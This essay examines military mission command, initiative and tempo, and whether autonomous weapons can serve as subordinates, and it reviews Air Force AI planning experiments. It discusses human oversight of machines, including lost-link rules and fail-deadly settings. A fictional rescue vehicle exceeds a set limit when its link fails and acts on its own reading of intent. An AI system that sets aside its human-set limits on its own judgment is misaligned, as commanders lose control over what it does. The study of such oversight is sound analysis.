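"Initiative" in these manuals can mean something a lieutenant shows or something an army holds. The first, disciplined initiative, means that a subordinate follows the plan until she realises it no longer suits the situation, then acts to achieve her commander's intent and reports when she can. The manual says that subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to do so. Before acting, they have to consider whether the action will further the intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. They should call their commander first if there is time. If they are unsure whether to call or to seize a brief opportunity, they should act, provided the action stays within the intent.

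The manual defines operational initiative as "the setting of tempo and terms of action throughout an operation". The side that has it chooses where and when to fight, and its enemy has to respond. An army of obedient officers could have operational initiative simply because it had more tanks and attacked first, while junior leaders in a beaten army may show a great deal of disciplined initiative as they try to get their soldiers home.

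*Initiative*, an undated Army course text, uses the word in both senses in a single paragraph. For the whole force, initiative means making the enemy conform to the force's purpose and tempo while keeping its own freedom of action. For individuals, it means being willing and able to act independently within the higher commander's intent. Because the two senses share a word, a reader could easily conclude that encouraging individual initiative is the same as achieving initiative for the whole force.

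The phrase "decisive initiative" does not appear in the 2019 manual's discussion of either sense of initiative. It most naturally means operational initiative, because a force's hold over its enemy can decide a battle. But under the manual, subordinates should also "act decisively", so the phrase could equally describe a subordinate's initiative. Writers who use it should say which sense they mean.

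Doctrine links the two senses of initiative through the enemy's reactions. No single commander can know enough, or decide quickly enough, to make every important choice in a battle. The subordinate on the spot sees a change first. If she acts at once, the enemy has to deal with something he did not plan for, and meanwhile another subordinate does the same elsewhere. When this happens often enough, the enemy is mostly reacting. The manual states only that many such acts over time set "the conditions" for seizing operational initiative, not that they guarantee it.

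Its main example is the American parachute landing in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found instead of hiding or spending hours looking for their units. They cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and ambushed convoys. Defenders assumed a large attack wherever anyone reported paratroopers, and the most exaggerated reports put the number of attackers at ten times the real figure. Some German commanders counterattacked where there was no enemy, while others stayed in their positions or surrendered to much smaller forces.

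The manual credits these groups with much of the operation's success. The main landing from the sea presumably mattered more to the outcome on the island, but the story shows how the mechanism can work. The groups could act without coordination because their purpose was to disrupt the defence ahead of the landing, and almost any attack would do that. Being scattered even helped, since it made them look like a larger force.

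### When initiative costs the advantage

The German army ran into the opposite case in 1914. Its plan sent its strongest armies through Belgium in a wide arc to envelop the French. Moltke's nephew, also named Helmuth, directed the campaign from Luxembourg, far behind the front and with slow, unreliable communications. Early in September he told Alexander von Kluck, whose First Army was on the outer edge of the arc, to follow the neighbouring Second Army and guard the flank facing Paris. The same order called for driving the French south-east, away from Paris.

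Kluck was already well ahead of the Second Army and closer to the retreating French. He judged that only his army could catch them, so he pressed on across the Marne. A new French army then attacked his flank from the direction of Paris. He turned to meet it, which opened a gap between his army and the Second Army, and British and French troops marched into the gap. Within days the Germans were retreating and had lost the operational initiative they had held since August.

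Kluck could fairly claim to have served his commander's intent, and his decision was much like the captain's. He misjudged the danger to the rest of the operation, which he was worst placed to see. The usual case for mission command rests on the officer at the front knowing more than headquarters about the local situation, but he may not know more about the neighbouring army's. It would therefore be unfair to blame initiative alone. A thesis on mission command in 1914 attributes the failure partly to Auftragstaktik but also to the command structure and communications, at a time when war required a different balance between initiative and synchronisation than it had in 1870.

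The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is harder to judge. According to *The Operations Process* (2022), John Waldron, who led a squadron of torpedo bombers, thought his group commander was flying the wrong way. He broke formation, found the Japanese carriers and attacked them without fighter cover, and the Japanese shot down his entire squadron. Clarence McClusky, who was leading dive bombers from another carrier, reached the place where he expected the enemy and found empty sea. He was short of fuel and could not radio for orders, but he kept searching. His aircraft found the carriers and wrecked two.

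The account credits McClusky with disciplined initiative. Yet both he and Waldron departed from a plan that wasn't working, and Waldron was right about where the enemy was. One difference is that Waldron's choice separated his bombers from the rest of the group, which they needed. Another is luck. Officers probably call initiative "disciplined" partly because of how things turned out, which a lieutenant trying to apply the principle can't know in advance.

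Too much coordination can also lose an advantage. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, American forces in the 1991 Gulf War kept rigidly to their control measures, the lines and boundaries that govern where units may move. As a result, the large turning movement into Iraq pushed the Republican Guard out of the back of the trap instead of closing it, and the Guard was able to fight again a few weeks later. Unlike Kluck, who outran his neighbours, commanders in 1991 held units back to keep them in line. Judging by these cases, the argument that disciplined initiative produces operational initiative holds best where subordinates' actions can succeed separately, as in Sicily, and is weakest where one unit's safety depends on another being where the plan put it.

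### What the superior hands over

Officers who favour mission command disagree about what it delegates. On the narrowest reading, the superior sets both the task and the method, and the subordinate adjusts only the details. On a broader reading, the subordinate also chooses the method. On the broadest, she may set aside the task if it no longer serves the purpose.

The US Air Force's wording leans towards the narrow meaning of initiative. Its doctrine joins mission command to a framework of "Centralized Command-Distributed Control-Decentralized Execution", according to *Air Force doctrine realigns to create a more lethal, resilient force*. Air campaigns have long run on an air tasking order, a schedule that matches aircraft to missions and times. A pilot may have a good deal of freedom in how she flies the attack but usually did not choose the target. Targets are chosen centrally because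 aircraft are scarce, one strike may need tankers and escorts from several bases, and a mistake over a distant city can have political consequences. This arrangement delegates much less than Moltke did, and distributed control is presumably meant to pass more authority down the chain.

Boone takes the broader view, in which commanders decide the "what" and subordinates work out the "how". Under the Army's manual, mission orders likewise should not "dictate how a task is to be accomplished". The Army also uses the phrase "decentralized execution", but defines it as delegating the authority to make decisions and adjust assigned tasks. Some of the dispute is therefore about words, since an airman and a soldier can both endorse decentralised execution and mean different things by it.

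The disagreement affects what the captain may do. Suppose the colonel had ordered her to hold the north bridge. Freedom over execution would let her decide when each platoon should fire, and freedom over method would let her decide how to arrange the defence. Neither would let her leave for the south bridge, which is the only decision that matters once the tanks have turned. The German tradition allowed an officer to depart from the task itself if the situation had changed fundamentally, and the 2019 manual allows the same when orders no longer apply. Under the Army's version, commanders therefore normally delegate the method, delegate the task only in exceptional circumstances, and never delegate the purpose.

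This broadest reading probably earns mission command its reputation, because it covers situations that commanders did not foresee in their orders. It is also the riskiest, as Kluck's superiors found out. If they had delegated only the method, Kluck would still have had to guard the flank, though he could have chosen how.

### Command by negation

The US Navy developed a different compromise in the 1980s, known as command by negation. An officer reports his intentions and goes ahead unless his superior tells him to stop. The traditional signal is UNODIR, short for "unless otherwise directed". By the 1980s, aircraft, satellites and underwater sensors were sending the officer in tactical command of a fleet more information than one person could handle. He could no longer direct every ship, but he could still watch his subordinates and overrule them.

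Mission command and command by negation both let a subordinate act without prior approval. Under mission command, the superior sets limits in advance and may hear nothing until afterwards. Under command by negation, the superior also keeps a veto over each action and needs a stream of reports to use it. Under the Army's manual, subordinates follow this naval practice when communications allow, reporting what they intend to do and then proceeding unless their commander specifically forbids it. The captain worked this way until the jamming began, after which she had only her commander's intent to guide her. Armed machines with a human on the loop also act unless stopped, but they don't have an officer's duty to consider the wider plan.

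The veto can cause problems even when the radio works. A commander who receives constant reports may start managing every ship, which delegation is meant to prevent. A subordinate may also make a tactically sensible move that escalates a crisis before anyone senior understands what it means. Silence is ambiguous, because the superior may have approved the report, not yet read it, or never received it. Command by negation works much better for a ship that takes an hour to reach its new position than for a missile exchange that is over in a minute.

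## Machines as subordinates under mission command

When the jamming began, the captain at the river used mission command to decide how to act without new orders. Whether mission command could also apply to her six robots depends on what its principles require of a subordinate. Three works examine those principles one by one and reach different conclusions.

Robert Bunker, who taught at the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, thought that mission command and machines were a poor fit. In the opening of his paper, carried by Small Wars Journal as *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), he wrote that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human C2", or command and control. Decisions under it draw on feeling and moral sense, and machines do not feel fear or comradeship, or understand honour. According to AUSA, the association that published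 the paper, one of his main questions was whether anyone could ever fully trust a machine with decisions that people used to make.

Curtis Michael, a US Air Force major studying at Fort Leavenworth, was much more optimistic in a monograph he finished the same month. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) argued that the seven principles were a good way to manage such weapons because soldiers had already tested the principles in combat and found them suited to ambiguous situations. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues revisited Bunker's verdicts and changed every "yes and no" to "yes".

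| Principle | What would replace it in a machine | Bunker | Michael | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Test results | Yes | Essential, but slow and costly to build | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | A record of reliability | No | Built through testing and shared experience | No, but one-way confidence may do |
| Shared understanding | A specification | Yes and no | Built through clear exchange of information | Yes, in a functional sense |
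| Commander's intent | Goals and limits the machine can process | Yes and no | Programmed in when nobody supervises | Yes |
| Mission orders | A task with the method left open | Yes and no | Programmed in when nobody supervises | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | A choice among authorised actions | Yes and no | As much as the commander's view of risk allows | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Estimated odds and thresholds | Yes | The commander's to accept | Yes |

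### What the principles ask of a machine

Competence is the easiest principle of mission command to apply to machines, because a force can test a machine much as it tests a gun crew. But a machine's test results are a weaker guide to how it will perform in other conditions. A colonel who has watched a company hold a river crossing in training can reasonably infer that it would also manage a road junction. If a robot has passed its tests on open roads in summer, he still has little evidence of how it would behave in a burning town.

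None of these writers thinks that a machine can trust its commander. A captain relies on a colonel's backing in a way that a robot does not. Viher (2020), reviewing Bunker's paper in the Croatian journal *Strategos*, explains that Bunker saw trust as an emotional bond that people form over time. Hepworth and colleagues think the commander's confidence in the machine could be enough if the machine is reliable and people keep some oversight. They are probably right that the machine's inability to trust matters less than it seems to. Armies want subordinates to trust their superiors largely so that they will dare to act without permission, and a robot does not need that encouragement.

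The commander's confidence in the machine has to come mostly from testing. Michael calls trust the "golden thread" that ties the principles together, and he argues that a weapon needs much more testing if nobody will be close by to help when it meets something unfamiliar. Familiarity also affects trust. In a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, which Michael cites, troops who direct air strikes from the ground rated drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of working with drones were more likely to prefer them.

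However, confidence that grows with exposure may not be deserved. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weighs familiar data. The soldiers could easily take this for affection and start treating the vehicle like the platoon's working dog, but people who are fond of a machine are probably poor judges of what it can do.

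For a machine, shared understanding becomes a specification, a description of the mission and its limits that the machine can process and the commander can check. Bunker thought that machines could share an understanding in the logical sense but not in the moral one. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that machines can share understanding, but mainly by lowering the requirement to a working model of the mission, which a machine can hold even if it does not understand the mission as a person would. They also concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, often with questionnaires, and that nobody has yet defined it for the machine. Commanders usually check understanding with a back brief, in which the subordinate explains the plan before starting. A machine can produce one too, but Michael would rather have an officer's spoken answer and body language than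 "a blinking green light".

Bunker concluded that machines could handle intent, mission orders and initiative where mathematics can define the problem well, but not as the situation becomes more complex. According to Viher, his examples of machine success were chess, Go and poker, all of which have fixed rules. This conclusion is now more dated than his others. Language models can now carry out a loosely worded instruction over many steps. Hepworth and colleagues expect commanders to give robots orders aloud, and the machines that receive them to split them up and delegate the parts to other machines. If the first machine misunderstands the commander's purpose, the mistake could spread to all the others.

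Bunker and Hepworth et al. agree that machines can accept risk because they can calculate the odds of each outcome. I think this is their weakest answer, because calculating a risk is different from accepting it.

A robot has nothing to lose when it takes a risk, unlike a lieutenant, who stakes her soldiers, her career and perhaps her life. Michael's account is more convincing because in it the commander decides how much risk to accept and states this in the orders. He adds that because armed robots put fewer of their own soldiers in danger, commanders will worry more about escalation and civilian deaths, so even a small unit's decision to use an armed robot could have strategic consequences.

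### How tightly to hold the machine

Michael expected American commanders to keep armed machines on either a short or a long tether. On a short tether, a person works alongside the machine and supplies the judgement, as when a fighter pilot decides how freely an accompanying drone may act. Because the pilot knows the commander's intent, nobody has to program it into the drone. On a long tether, the machine operates with little supervision, so people must program it with its orders, the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the law of war. The right length depends partly on where the machine operates. A long tether is easier to justify for a weapon that hunts submarines, because it is unlikely to encounter a civilian one.

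A year earlier, Pritchard, a US Army major at the same school, had proposed a finer scale in *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art* (2019). The paper calls the relationship between a commander and an autonomous system "grip", by analogy with how a person holds a tool. Grip depends on autonomy, or how far the machine may act without a person's approval, and on role-exchange, or how far the machine takes over the commander's own work of designing the operation. Together they give four forms of grip.

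| | A person designs the operation | The machine designs the operation |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves actions** | Fully closed: software finds patterns, sorts out schedules and makes recommendations | Semi-closed: software proposes plans, perhaps including ones that staff would reject outright, and a person decides |
| **The machine acts by itself** | Semi-open: the machine carries out a human plan without interpreting its intent | Fully open: the machine plans and acts, with the highest tempo and the most risk |

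Pritchard expected the semi-open form to become the most common, and it fits the captain's robots well. By his definition, such a machine does not interpret intent, so it is a poor candidate for a subordinate under mission command. He also warned that a semi-open machine that has lost contact will gradually come to work from a different picture of the situation than the rest of the force, so different units may end up carrying out different versions of the plan. The robots at the north bridge, for example, would still be guarding it after the rest of the company had gone south.

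A commander could use several forms at once, for example with looser control at the front than in rear areas. The staff would advise on when to change forms, and the commander would weigh trust against risk. Pritchard expected theatre commanders or their superiors to keep authority over some choices, such as whether a weapon that loses contact should shut itself down ("fail-safe") or fight on until the enemy destroys it ("fail-deadly"). A captain might therefore have no say in what her own robots do when they lose contact.

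### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues in Australia want to replace "meaningful human control", the standard under which a person must be able to oversee a weapon and intervene. They object that such oversight often needs a constant communications link, which the enemy can jam, and that it gives up much of the benefit of autonomy. Under their alternative, "meaningful human command", the commander sets the purpose and the limits, and the machine decides how to act within them. Accountability would depend on the whole unit and its chain of command instead of on one supervisor's ability to stop the machine. Robots would have something like a rank, to show what they are fit to do and where they belong in the chain.

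The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who modelled her proposal on the advance directives in which patients state what care they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander would likewise write down beforehand what a machine may do in various circumstances. Hepworth and colleagues rely more on the machine's ability to work from the commander's intent.

They illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. A soldier needs surgery after an attack, and enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send a helicopter. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle instead, which offers three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle is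 to notify the commander and recommend what to do.

Dust on the trail soon makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3% to the travel time, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails because the vehicle has entered a dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. While it is on the detour, the commander receives the notification and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

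The story explains the proposal well but is weak evidence for it. Hepworth and colleagues use it to reassess Bunker's verdicts, but the vehicle succeeds because they wrote the story that way. They also chose an easy case, since nobody would want the vehicle to wait beside a fallen tree with a dying soldier on board, and it carries no weapon that could kill the wrong person.

The commander also never said what the vehicle should do under the 5% rule if nobody answered. If its engineers had already given it a rule for dead zones, it was following a contingency plan. Otherwise, it set aside a limit based on its own interpretation of the commander's purpose, which is much closer to disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues mention fail-safe protocols but also say that nobody had programmed the vehicle for this event, so the story seems to contain some of both.

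Current American policy would forbid an armed machine to use the kind of initiative that makes the rescue vehicle look like a good subordinate, at least as Brennan Deveraux of the Strategic Studies Institute reads it. Deveraux (2026) writes in *A Human-Centric Framework* that a weapon that cannot complete its mission within the set limits may not change the mission or continue "under a broader intent". If it cannot reach an operator, it must return to base or destroy itself.

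### Deciding before the fight

In *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Foreign Affairs, March 2026), the retired American general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan call autonomy a "command-design problem", which puts the burden on the commander rather than the machine. They expect formations of machines, as large as a platoon or even a battalion, that coordinate with one another and keep fighting after jamming has cut them off. No commander could steer such a formation or approve each of its strikes, so commanders would have to do most of their work before launch.

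Commanders would turn their intent into terms precise enough for a machine. They would specify what counts as success, which actions they permit and prohibit, where and for how long the machines may operate, and when the machines must stop. They would also decide what happens if the link fails or the machines meet something nobody anticipated. In one example from the essay, machines may attack armoured vehicles in a set corridor but need human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Petraeus and Flanagan would leave people to judge when to escalate, how to deal with the population and whether a strike serves the political aim.

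They compare this to delegating to a trusted subordinate, but say it requires far more rigorous planning because software acts faster and may be out of reach. Officers would also need different training, because military schools do not yet systematically teach commanders how autonomous systems behave when sensors fail or how to give programmers useful direction.

Deveraux addresses the same problem from inside the rules. He complains that the Pentagon's directive explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders little help in using them. The word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times. He proposes four principles for employing such weapons:

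- **Certification.** One organisation would own the training and doctrine, and operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions.
- **Authority.** Policy would state which commander may release which weapon. A division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.
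- **Restrictions.** Staffs would work through a checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas, target types for each phase, and how long a weapon may go without human contact.
- **Accountability.** Units would investigate every unintended attack and might report it to a shared database, as they do with aviation accidents.

Deveraux applies these principles to several hypothetical missions. In one, drones circle above an enemy supply road and attack only if they see a fuel carrier or at least three vehicles together. Good limits are hard to write, since three cars full of refugees would meet the second condition unless the order also narrowed the type of vehicle. Deveraux does want commanders to refine such limits for each mission. Like Schraagen, he argues that people stay in control of such weapons through the choices they make beforehand, and he extends the argument to mines.

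American doctrine does not yet reflect these proposals. Petraeus and Flanagan wrote in March 2026 that no joint doctrine for autonomous formations existed and that no major command was responsible for writing it. Revising core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months, so a revision started that month would not appear before the summer of 2027. They suggested that theatre commanders publish provisional guidance in the meantime. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, but the revision does not cover how a formation of machines should fight. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could write the missing doctrine, though its stated mission is mostly about equipment.

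### A mission order for six robots

The captain's robots show what this design work involves. A hospital stands on the far bank of the river, 800 metres from the north bridge and close to the road that the tanks would use. The colonel has given her this intent:

> No enemy tank is to be across the river at nightfall, because the brigade needs the night to prepare its defences. Spare the hospital on the far bank, which is still treating patients.

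A lieutenant could start work with those two sentences. For the robots, the captain has to write something more like this:

| Part of the order | What the captain decides | What the intent told her |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep enemy tanks from crossing the north bridge | The purpose, but not which bridge |
| Area | The bridge and the first kilometre of road beyond it | Nothing |
| Time limit | From 4 pm until dark, at 8.30 pm | When to finish |
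| Target class | Enemy tanks and other tracked armoured vehicles | Tanks |
| Prohibited targets | Wheeled vehicles, people on foot, and crews who are surrendering | Nothing |
| Human confirmation | Any target within 500 metres of the hospital | That the hospital matters, but no distance |
| Abort conditions | Friendly troops enter the area, or a robot can no longer tell tracked vehicles from wheeled ones | Nothing |
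| If the link fails | Carry on outside the hospital zone until dark, hold fire inside it, then withdraw | Nothing |
| Anything unforeseen | Hold fire and report | Nothing |

The intent leaves most of this undecided. A lieutenant would fill most of the gaps with training and common sense, but the captain has to fill them for the robots herself, and each choice has a drawback. The hospital zone protects the patients but also creates a stretch of road where the robots cannot fire once the link has failed. An enemy who worked that out could wait there safely.

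Jamming cuts the link at 6 pm. Twenty minutes later, eight army trucks carrying sections of a floating bridge drive past the far end of the bridge, with no tanks in sight. The robots detect the trucks but hold fire because the order prohibits wheeled targets. Enemy engineers assemble the floating bridge two kilometres upstream, outside the robots' area, and the first tanks cross at 8 pm. The colonel's intent has failed even though the robots followed the order exactly.

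A lieutenant with a platoon in the same place would probably realise what the trucks were for. Her orders were about tanks, but these tanks need a bridge, and enemy trucks carrying one are a military target. She would have to weigh an attack against the wider plan, since firing now would reveal her position before the tanks arrive. She might attack, follow the trucks upstream or send a runner to the captain. She could also make a bad mistake, such as taking a builder's steel beams for bridge parts.

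The captain acted reasonably when she ruled out wheeled vehicles. Deveraux suggests the same restriction for those easily mistaken for civilian traffic. The captain could add bridging equipment to the target class next time, but that would only prepare her for the same surprise again.

A more capable machine might infer that the trucks threatened the purpose of the mission. It still could not attack them, because the order prohibits the target and the policy Deveraux describes does not let a weapon act on the broader intent instead. The robot and the lieutenant therefore differ partly in what they are permitted to do, and better software alone would not change that.

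The same order could also permit too much, because a robot's consistency protects the patients only as long as the order matches the facts. If the hospital's staff had moved their patients that afternoon to a school beside the bridge, the 500-metre zone would still surround the empty hospital. The robots could then fire at a tank outside the school without human approval, whereas the lieutenant would see the stretchers and realise that the patients had moved.

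### Whether these are just detailed orders

Critics can object that limits written in advance are detailed orders, which mission command was meant to replace. NDU Press (2017) distinguishes ways of command partly by how specific the orders are, and the order to the robots is very specific. That order also conflicts with Moltke's preference for short, general orders, because an order to a machine must become longer and more exact as supervision loosens.

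The best reply is that a limit is different from a method. Mission command has always worked within limits, such as boundaries between units and rules of engagement. The captain's order still leaves much of the method to the robots, which may choose where to wait, which of them watches the road and which tank to attack first. *Autonomy on the Battlefield* makes a similar distinction when it says a commander can "delegate control to a machine while maintaining command".

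This reply works for the freedom to choose a method but not for the freedom to set aside the task, which the lieutenant needed when the trucks appeared. Machines can therefore be subordinates in Boone's sense, working out the "how" for themselves, but not yet in the broadest sense, partly because they may misjudge the purpose and partly because their commanders do not allow them to act on it.

Mission command can still operate between the colonel and the captain, however detailed her instructions to the robots are. The colonel gave her a two-sentence order and left her to decide how to use the machines. But once her link to the robots fails, she can no longer correct her instructions, and only a person at the scene can respond to something they left out. She would have done well to post a lieutenant with soldiers within sight of the north bridge, with authority to act on the colonel's intent.

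## Tempo: what machines speed up and what they leave slow

The second claim behind autonomous warfare is that machines raise tempo. Tempo is always relative to the enemy, while a force can measure its speed without reference to one. If the captain at the river cuts the time she needs to shift a platoon between bridges from 20 minutes to 10, she has become faster. But if the enemy's tanks can make the same move in five minutes, they still have the higher tempo. She could also gain tempo without moving any faster, by felling trees across the road to slow the tanks.

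Doubt can slow an opponent, as the felled trees did. *Colonel John Boyd’s Thoughts on Disruption* argues that uncertainty makes an opponent's decisions slower and worse, even when he is far from panic. The scattered paratroopers in Sicily had this effect on German commanders, some of whom counterattacked empty ground.

James Mingus, a retired vice chief of staff of the US Army, and Maggie Harris write in an article for the Modern War Institute that autonomous systems "accelerate the tempo of battle". They also point out that machines do not tire. That could matter as much as quick reactions, since a force that keeps up a moderate pace for three days may get more done than one that moves fast and then has to sleep. Neither advantage guarantees a higher tempo, because the enemy may have machines too.

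### Boyd's decision cycle

Most military arguments about tempo go back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired as a colonel in 1975 and then spent years on a set of briefings. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a collection of his slides that Air University Press published two decades after his death, treats combat as a contest between two repeating cycles. Each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, a cycle usually called the OODA loop. At the river, the lookouts see the tanks turn. The captain works out that the tanks are heading for the south bridge rather than withdrawing, and she decides to send a platoon. The platoon drives off, which changes what both sides see next.

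Boyd's idea of tempo began with aircraft. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent while turning more tightly, so that it could, for example, make a pursuer overshoot. This required switching quickly from one manoeuvre to another, which is different from having a high top speed. He then generalised the idea, arguing that to win, a force should operate at "a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, get inside their cycle. By the time the enemy has understood one move, the situation has changed again. Boyd wanted to compress his own side's time and stretch out the enemy's, until the enemy overreacted to some things and underreacted to others.

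He called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Orientation is the picture of the world that people build from their culture, their experience and what is happening around them. If the captain had believed that the tanks were retreating, a quicker decision would only have helped the enemy.

Boyd also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative end in chaos. Kluck's advance across the Marne in 1914 is a good example, since he moved quickly but out of step with his neighbours. Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, explains that rapidity for Boyd included knowing when to slow down. Boyd did not expect speed to come mainly from equipment. He criticised designs for command that relied on ever more sensors and communications, and thought people with enough shared experience could coordinate with few words.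 His briefings therefore support mission command more directly than they support planning software.

People often reduce Boyd's ideas to "go faster", and he was partly to blame because many of his slides praise speed. Chet Richards, who helped with some later drafts, recalls in *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* that Boyd was still describing the loop as a simple sequence of four steps in 1989. Boyd didn't draw the fuller version, which is not a simple circle, until the 1990s.

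The Center for a New American Security's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020) adapted Boyd's loop to networks of people and machines. It proposed that American forces aim to operate faster than the enemy, which it called a higher "relative system operating tempo". It also described the work each step involves at the level of a whole campaign. Staffs have to scan the battlespace, make sense of what they find, help the commander form an intent, compare courses of action, turn one of them into orders and send the orders out. The paper proposed that machines help with all of this, with software speeding up the thinking and robots speeding up the action.

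### What a faster first step is worth

A machine that does one part of the cycle much faster may not make the whole cycle much faster. Suppose, using invented figures, that the captain needs 30 minutes to respond when the tanks turn. She and her staff spend 12 minutes collecting reports and working out what the enemy is doing, 10 minutes deciding, and 8 minutes getting soldiers to the other bridge. Then she receives software that does the first part in one minute.

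| | Observe and orient | Decide | Act | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 12 min | 10 min | 8 min | 30 min | – |
| Software takes one minute | 1 min | 10 min | 8 min | 19 min | 1.6 times |
| Software takes no time at all | 0 min | 10 min | 8 min | 18 min | 1.67 times |
| One minute, and she decides in two | 1 min | 2 min | 8 min | 11 min | 2.7 times |
| Software also decides, instantly | 0 min | 0 min | 8 min | 8 min | 3.75 times |

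The software does its part 12 times as fast, but the company responds only about 1.6 times as fast. Even software that took no time could not raise that above 1.67, because 18 of the original 30 minutes lie outside its part. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a machine handles a fraction *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Here *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 12.

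Whether a 1.6-fold speedup matters depends on how soon the enemy arrives. If the tanks need 25 minutes to reach the south bridge, the captain arrives five minutes late without the software and six minutes early with it, which could decide the battle. If they need 40 minutes, she gets there first either way. If they need 15, she is late even with the software, unless she decides in less than six minutes.

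That last case shows why pressure to save time moves to the decision. Deciding took a third of the original cycle and takes just over half of the new one. Once the staff work is nearly instant, and because nobody can shorten the road, the captain's ten minutes of thinking look like the obvious thing to cut. Her superiors might reasonably ask why she needs them. But any further minutes saved would have to come out of the time she needs to exercise a real veto.

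The table is based on the generous assumption that software can speed up orientation as easily as observation. A program can sort 200 drone images in a moment, but the captain still has to understand the result before she is oriented in Boyd's sense.

The sum also assumes that one step ends before the next begins, which the British officer Jim Storr disputed. A division takes about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan it, so its loop ought to last 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. He concluded that forces observe, orient and act all the time, but decide only occasionally.

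The software adds little speed even when the steps overlap. Suppose separate people in the captain's company work on each step continuously, as on a production line. The slowest step then sets the pace, so the company can make a new move every 12 minutes without the software and every ten minutes with it, which is only 1.2 times as fast. With the software, the slowest step is again the captain's decision.

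### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested how quickly software can plan in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in which military crews and software developers work together in Las Vegas for two weeks. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the first took place in April 2025 and produced small programs to help with battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight. The Air Force said that the programs made decisions seven times as fast as people, with no more mistakes. Later experiments produced larger gains.

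| Experiment | People using their usual methods | Software, or people using it | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy level with people's, but some plans would not work |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes to produce plans | Under 1 minute | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |
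| MASH, May 2026 | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time | Operators reported accurate options |

In DASH 2, staff and software each planned strikes on a list of targets using the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense calculated in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software produced plans about 400 times as fast. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* gives a different measure, 30 times as many options as teams without the software. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that not all the machine plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as not allowing for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his caution with an enthusiastic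 Air Force press release from a few days earlier.

According to official results from the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon), two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for a single problem, and ten seconds is hardly enough to notice a wrong sensor. In one case, 70% of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. The developers had only two weeks, so later versions should do better, but a staff would still need a way to choose among hundreds of plans.

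DASH 3 is better evidence because its organisers published a score for quality. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that seven teams, six from industry and one from the military, built tools for American, Canadian and British operators. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting ship. The best tool far outperformed the people on both speed and quality.

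Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reworked the data beforehand so that its program could use all of it.

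Some of these conditions are fair, because war does present tired people with unfamiliar problems, and software that remembers the whole briefing has a real advantage. It is less fair to compare the best of several tools with people's typical performance, or to time the tools without counting the company's preparation. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense mentions hiding from the graders whether a person or a program had written each plan. The organisers also had to add the effects of weather by hand.

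Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that units can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, eliminating one would cut planning time by only 8%. The Air Force evidently saw the problem, because its next experiment joined several steps. In May 2026 the first Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint, or MASH, linked programs that suggested what to do about a target, ranked the means of doing it and added the supporting forces. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that, according to one captain, his team could now finish five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier.

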